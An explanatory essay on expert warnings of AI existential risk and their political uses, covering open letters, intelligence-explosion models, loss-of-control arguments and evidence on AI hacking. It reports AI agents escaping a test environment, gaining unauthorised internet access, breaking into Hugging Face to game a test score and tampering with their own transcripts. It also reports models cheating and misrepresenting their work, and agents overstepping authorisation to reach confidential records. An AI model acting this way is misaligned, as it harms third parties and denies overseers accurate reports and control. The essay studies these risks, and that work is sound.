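# Expert Warnings of Existential Risk from Superintelligent AI and Their Political Uses

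## Who warned of what, from 2014 to 2026

Since 2014 a growing number of scientists, executives and public figures have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life or human control over the future. The earliest appeals were for other researchers to study the problem. From 2023 the appeals were directed at companies and governments, and the signatories came to include the people who build the most capable systems.

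Five terms are central to the dispute. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that outperforms people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that surpassed the best chemists at chemistry, the best lawyers at law, and the best people in most other professions would qualify, but a chess program would not because it excels at only one task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A virus that could kill everyone poses such a risk. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, for instance because it has copied itself to computers its operators cannot reach. A *frontier model* is a general AI model that is among the most capable when it is built, as GPT-4, from the US company OpenAI, was in March 2023. *Regulatory capture* is the shaping of public rules to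 serve the industry they govern, as when large firms press for a licence that no newcomer can afford.

Public debate also conflates three dangers that work in different ways. Superintelligent systems beyond human control do not yet exist, but they would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. New kinds of cyber attack require only a system that can find and exploit software flaws. Mass disinformation requires even less, since people can already use AI to write falsehoods in bulk. Evidence about one danger therefore does little to settle questions about the other two.

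### 2014 to 2023

By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had said publicly that superhuman AI could bring incalculable benefits, but could also end the human race if people deployed it carelessly. Both sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks. The institute drafted an open letter, circulated it at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and published it on 12 January 2015. The initial signatories numbered more than 150 and included Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. They asked for research into how to check that a system does what its designers intended, how to secure it, and how to correct it if they built it wrongly. The accompanying research agenda also covered self-driving cars, autonomous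 weapons, privacy and jobs.

The letter, which did not commit any company to anything, was deliberately broad. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated it, wanted people who feared superintelligence to be able to sign it together with people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field.

Eight years later the Future of Life Institute went much further. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules under independent audit. The letter also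 called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market.

By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize). A few DeepMind researchers signed too, but the institute's sample of prominent signatories contains no head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. The letter's first footnote cites a paper co-written by the AI ethics researcher Timnit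 Gebru, but she argued that the letter amplified a science-fiction scenario instead of the problems AI already causes.

No pause followed. Tegmark told MIT Technology Review in *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that people now felt safe voicing such concerns, which had been one of the letter's aims, but that the companies were still going "full steam ahead" and the United States had no meaningful regulation. Aguirre (2024) reported for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures by its first anniversary.

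The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, instead asked for almost nothing. Its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023, says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed the single sentence because he expected it to win broader agreement than a letter. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

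The statement's brevity drew in executives who had not signed the March letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Because the statement makes no demands on companies, an executive's signature shows what he was willing to say in public, but not what he would give up.

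Politicians quickly noticed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. The White House press secretary said that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. Some newspapers suspected a public relations exercise or an attempt at regulatory capture. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, responded to the complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from more immediate problems. He said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent and that societies can manage several risks at once.

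### 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had before. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports the attempt. Russell, who signed, described this as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. The statement does not specify who would establish the scientific consensus or how the public would give its consent. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's context paragraph refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most", a threshold that developers would reach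 sooner.

More than 700 people had signed at the launch on 22 October, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the political range of the signatories was new. They included the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hardin names no head of a leading AI company among the signatories.

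The institute published a national poll with the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That claim goes further than the figure supports, because a person can reject unregulated development without having any view on superintelligence. The institute was also polling on its own cause.

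Nine months later, the companies' own staff wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that their employers could be close to automating AI research. They feared that success would lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after a disclosure by OpenAI that had shaken the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

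The employees asked the US government to support international work on the engineering and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They requested the means to slow down, though Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented this as a call to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* rightly describes it as a request for brakes.

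An early copy of the statement carries 1,171 names, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior managers at Google. They agree on little. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, though he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the statement, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it does not state the full extent of the existential threat, so people can sign without accepting a particular view of the danger. The signatures are therefore good evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence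 of how many expect a catastrophe.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing AI development, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

Jacob Coxon went further than any of these texts when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, reproduces the posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In interviews he said that current models pose no risk of extinction,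 but that he fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He asked for coordination between the companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Two Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon also gave up money by leaving after four months, since employees' shares vest after six. In the same report, he said that he had not seen Anthropic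 compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. All this makes him a credible witness to what his colleagues believe, but his testimony adds little evidence on whether they are right.

Anthropic replied that it builds its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Within a week Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the pace of frontier development. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that other developers supported him, while policymakers' reactions varied. Supporters included Altman, Musk and Hassabis; President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the concern. On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control on the current path, an outcome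 that could end in extinction. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, declined to put a number on the risk and said that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable.

### Which warning names which danger

| Warning | Systems beyond control | Cyber attack | Mass disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Yes, as a research problem | Only computer security in general | No |
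| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction, with no cause given | No | Only in the press release |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Yes | Only "national security risks" | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | Only in a signatory's comment | No |
| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in the reported posts |

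Of the letters, only the one from March 2023 mentions disinformation. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda. Cyber attacks come up mostly in statements made alongside the letters. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in her personal comment that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. In the same weeks, Amodei raised cyber attacks in a different argument, about *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and change. A politician who cites "the experts' letters" to support measures against hacking or fake news is therefore citing them for risks that most of the letters don't mention.

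The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises, the models were looking for the answers to their own test. No person ordered the cyber attack, so it was also a failure of control, though the systems were far short of superintelligence.

### The positions in dispute

People who accept the warning believe that companies may soon build systems nobody can control, and that governments must act before then. Critics who find it overstated say that the danger is remote or speculative, and that rules to prevent it would do more harm than the danger itself. A third camp argues that the warning benefits companies, because talk of extinction advertises the power of their products and invites rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Others argue that it benefits states, which can use a threat to survival to justify exceptional powers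 and a race against their rivals.

Many people hold more than one of these views. Coxon believes the warning and also complains that the companies use fear of China and of each other as a reason to go faster. The columnist at TechCentral.ie takes the possibility of extinction seriously and also suspects that the "international coordination" OpenAI asks for could amount to an agreement between governments to regulate very little.

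## The case that superintelligent systems could end human control

People who fear losing control of AI mostly do not imagine a machine that hates them. They imagine one that pursues an aim its developers did not quite intend, so that any attempt to stop it becomes an obstacle. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning step by step, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others. It comes down to four premises:

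1. Developers find it hard to specify what they want a system to do.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to acquire resources.
3. AI that improves AI may advance faster than people can supervise it.
4. A system far more capable than its overseers could resist correction.

If all four hold, a mistake in a system's goals becomes permanent, because nobody can go back and fix it.

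Misuse could also lead to disaster, and it requires less capable systems than a loss of human control does. When a group uses AI to design a pathogen, the harmful intent comes from the group. Russell, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, thinks misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

### Hard-to-specify goals and useful means

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly that, and could not eat. A developer who rewards a program for passing tests runs the same risk, because the program may find a way to pass without doing the work. This difficulty supports a fear of losing control only if the gap between instruction and intention persists in much more capable systems and developers miss it until it is dangerous.

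Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Their evidence comes partly from test reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own 2026 models. Developers can try to correct the faults they catch in testing, and more capable systems may also understand instructions better. But the paper also finds that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, which is more worrying because the argument that AI could end human control depends on faults that people overlook.

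Hinton thinks the remedy is to train systems to behave well rather than pursue their goals at any cost. He told Channel 4 News that the large companies are doing the opposite and making systems cleverer and more determined, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*.

The second premise, which Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*, is that some means are useful for nearly any goal. A program whose only task is to sort a company's invoices will sort more of them if it has more computers and if nobody switches it off or changes its task. It therefore has a reason to stay on even if it does not value survival for its own sake. The means that Swoboda and colleagues list are self-preservation, resources, greater cognitive ability and an unchanged goal.

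This reasoning applies only to a system that plans over long periods and does not prioritise some limit on its behaviour over its goal. A program that finishes a short job and stops gains little from continuing to run. However, companies are building agents that work for hours or days, which is the kind of system the premise describes. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained internet access without authorisation and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Access and concealment were useful for pursuing an ordinary goal, as instrumental convergence would predict. The episode is still poor evidence of a lasting drive for power, because the agents were working on a single assigned task.

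### AI that does AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that recursive self-improvement would set off an "intelligence explosion" once machines surpassed people. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

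They concentrate on software because a company can start using a better model to research the next one almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture. Researchers at Forethought had already argued that software gains could keep accelerating progress even if the amount of hardware stayed constant.

The developers' own figures show AI taking over much of the work. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that its systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report containing the code figures, so the paper is not a fully independent check on them.

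AI doing a larger share of the work also does not necessarily mean faster progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* contrasts observers who see the beginnings of Good's loop with others who compare the adoption of AI tools to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems that do well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete.

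Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw early signs of a possible acceleration, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote an economic analysis of self-improvement with seven other economists to find out whether to expect an acceleration (METR, 2026). Citing that analysis, Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

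Predicting what would happen after full automation requires modelling, starting with the number of automated researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could produce 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the automated workforce at between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do such research now. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

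The second step is to ask whether so many researchers would keep finding improvements. The paper uses an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much difference extra labour makes, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. If r is below 1, the growing workforce can't make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and progress slows.

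Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages Chan and colleagues take from this work (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

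The result depends heavily on r, which is uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress slows. If r is 0.73 and β stays the same, each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about eight years.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a growth theory in which λ cannot exceed 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. One possible explanation, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a problem, is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. That would make the estimates of r too high.

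Computing power could also hold back the loop because researchers need it to run experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot set off an explosion, but nobody knows yet whether they must. Data may also run short, since progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slow results from the real world. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. The authors expect fast enough automation to overcome this obstacle, but they have no direct measurements of which tasks will remain difficult.

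Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, focuses on the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the *generation time*. He shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without reaching infinity at a particular date. Reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero, and a frontier training run can now take three months or more, although companies can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training. The tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' model does not require infinite growth, so Ord's result rules out only the most extreme scenarios. Even if the generation time stayed fixed, the jump from one model to the next could be very large.

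Speed is the weakest of the four premises, and most of the urgency depends on it. Hubinger says his worry is superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, and that current models pose a low risk. If AI research speeds up only modestly, people will have years to notice faults in one generation of systems before they build the next. They could still lose control, but only after repeated, visible failures.

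### Whether people could still correct the system

According to Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, a superintelligent system could anticipate attempts to control it, exploit unknown flaws in other systems and manipulate people, so regaining control would be virtually impossible. Pachocki, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, wrote that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities to become very useful or very dangerous.

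When sceptics ask how such a system would kill people, Russell gives two examples. The system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, perhaps by hacking into early-warning systems. He adds that chimpanzees could not list the ways people might wipe them out. According to Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that people would be like three-year-olds beside the most powerful systems.

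These comparisons explain why nobody can give a complete list of dangers, but they leave out an important difference. People design AI systems and control their electricity supply, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over people. For human correction to fail, a system must be better than people at the abilities that matter, such as hacking and persuasion, and have access to enough computers or people to use those abilities. Chan and colleagues say this might take a long time, because AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking well before it does so in general, and because physical experiments and supply chains remain slow.

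They also describe a less dramatic way of losing control, which I find more convincing than any comparison with animals.

As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to spot problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They may then rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A flawed system could pass its faults on to its successors. A company could lose control because it no longer understands its own work, even if no system escapes from a laboratory. Anthropic accepts the general point, writing in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

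### The argument from stakes

Many people who warn about superintelligent AI argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies action because the loss would be so great. They do not claim that disaster is likely. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 1 per cent chance to 80 million.

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying the most capable systems by a year would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that those systems would have prevented 6 million deaths that year through better medicine. The delay would then save about 13 times as many lives as it loses. It would remain worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

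The conclusion is much less secure if nobody knows the probability. It might be 10 per cent or 1 in 10,000, for example. At the lower figure the expected loss is 800,000 lives, so even a delay that removed the danger completely would do more harm than good. Giving the two figures equal weight produces an average of about 5 per cent, but nearly all of that comes from the higher figure, so the result depends mostly on how seriously someone takes that guess. Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because the stakes become so large that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice.

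The effect of a pause is as uncertain as the danger. Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If a pause is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, its expected benefit is zero, and the 6 million deaths remain.

Poorly founded probabilities therefore weaken the case for burdensome measures more than the case for light ones. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would impose little burden and would help determine how large the danger is. Chan and colleagues put such reporting first among their proposals.

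### Individual estimates

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was a personal estimate, as he said in his post, but the Korea Times' summary attributes it to Anthropic. Responding to the figure on BBC Newsnight, Hinton said that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports. In the same interview he said that his time horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or less, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). Coxon's reported statements give no percentage for extinction, but he told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

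| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | About 30 years |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10 per cent "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10 per cent | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Coxon, October 2026 | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control on the current path | No date |

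The estimates cover different outcomes and time periods. Coxon's refers to loss of control rather than extinction. Hinton's later figure is similar to his earlier one but covers a third of the time, so it implies a higher risk per year.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" and says that people can still manage the situation. He has a point about the percentages. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to study. Nobody can check whether a forecast of 10 per cent was right either, because the event would happen at most once.

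Hinton says in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable number as proof of safety, because a government that does nothing is also acting on an assumption about the risk. But it does not support 10 per cent in particular, because if nobody can make a sensible estimate, 1 per cent can't be ruled out either.

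The four premises help explain why informed people disagree so widely. Someone who gives each premise a 56 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about a 10 per cent chance that all four are true. Someone who gives each 32 per cent arrives at about 1 per cent. Fairly modest differences in judgement about each premise therefore produce a tenfold difference in the result. These numbers are best read as summaries of how convincing a person finds the argument, not as evidence for it.

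### A ban or supervised development

The experts who give these warnings also disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his co-author Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their argument that nothing stops AI at the human level, that goals set in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network they have "grown" rather than designed. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power.

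Hinton told the Guardian that he does not consider himself a doomer and still thinks AI could bring a bright future, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026). He wants companies to slow the race and hold off on recursive self-improvement until strict rules are in place. Russell calls for licensing, as in aviation and medicine.

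Chan and colleagues give the most detailed version of supervised development. They suggest that governments consider placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how fast capabilities may rise, and requiring some automated research to run on computers with no outside connection. They also want tools for verifying international agreements to slow AI development. They recognise that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

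In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a stricter limit, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it remains unclear what would count as meaningful approval. An engineer who clicks "accept" on thousands of changes a day would satisfy the wording without supervising the changes.

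The two camps disagree about whether people can learn from weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Supervised development depends on finding faults while systems are still easy to correct, and on keeping each jump in capability small enough that the lessons still apply to the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such lessons would carry over to a system that can rewrite itself. Ord, who does not argue for a general ban, warns that large jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

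## The evidence on cyber attacks and mass disinformation

Researchers can't test a superintelligent system, but they can measure how well existing models break into computers and change people's minds, and compare the results with predictions from 2023. The British government made some of the most specific predictions in *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, published that October. It expected AI to make cyber attacks faster, more effective and larger in scale, but thought AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. It also warned that realistic bots and fabricated media could pollute public debate, and that such media could make up a large share of online content by 2026.

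Altman gave the US Senate a narrower warning in May 2023. With a presidential election due the following year, he worried that models could spread disinformation by talking to people one at a time.

### Hacking on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of its hardest tests, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model that already has access to the network must complete 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover. The institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours to do the same. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

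The following month, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the same model. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
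| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | None reported |

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the first. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. But models from two companies can now finish an attack that no earlier model had finished.

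Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time each would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with less than three times at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because the test set has only six tasks that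 take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

These results show that the British government's forecast about hacking was narrowly correct. AI did not fully automate hacking by 2025, but a few months later models were completing whole attacks on test networks.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some people accuse the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens any claim that Anthropic's model is uniquely dangerous, but it is hardly reassuring about cyber attacks, since it means that more than one company can build such a model.

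Restrictions on the most capable models may also protect people only briefly. The AI Security Institute found that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Among open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. After publishing a model's parameters, a developer can't withdraw them from people who have downloaded them.

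### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points in each operation.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account. Some also thought the attackers had used ordinary tools and achieved little. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures how much of the work AI did, not how well the attack worked, and people still chose the targets.

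Other organisations have since described similar uses of AI. Google said it had stopped criminals who used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool before they could exploit it on a mass scale, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had repurposed a free security-testing tool to automate several stages of a break-in. Three days later, Google reported that attackers were using AI tools to automate live intrusions. Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* reports that India's computer emergency team warned of a fraud campaign in which AI tools cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours.

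These reports make Anthropic's general claim more credible but can't confirm its account of the espionage campaign. They also don't show how much additional damage AI has caused. To work that out, investigators would need to know which attacks would have failed or never happened without AI.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was different because nobody ordered it. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which is slightly different from stealing the answers. The agents had been given a hacking task, so their leaving the test matters more than the hacking itself.

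India's emergency team has described other cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation during research and evaluation and reached business records containing personal and confidential information. The organisations that held the records learned of the access only because the AI providers disclosed it, so any public count of such incidents depends heavily on what developers detect and choose to report.

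### The outages of autumn 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures disrupted email, air travel and banking, mostly in the United States. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, published by KSL, gives most of the dates and official explanations.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November (12 November in some reports) | Microsoft's email and office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer |
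| 13 November | US flights, which could not take off for more than four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | A system outage |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

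The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a cyber attack in any of these cases. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has publicly established who they were or whether they used AI.

AI could have contributed without attacking anything, by finding so many software flaws that organisations had to rush out fixes. A rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. This had already happened in October, when researchers' AI systems helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and the emergency fixes disrupted banks, airlines and government services.

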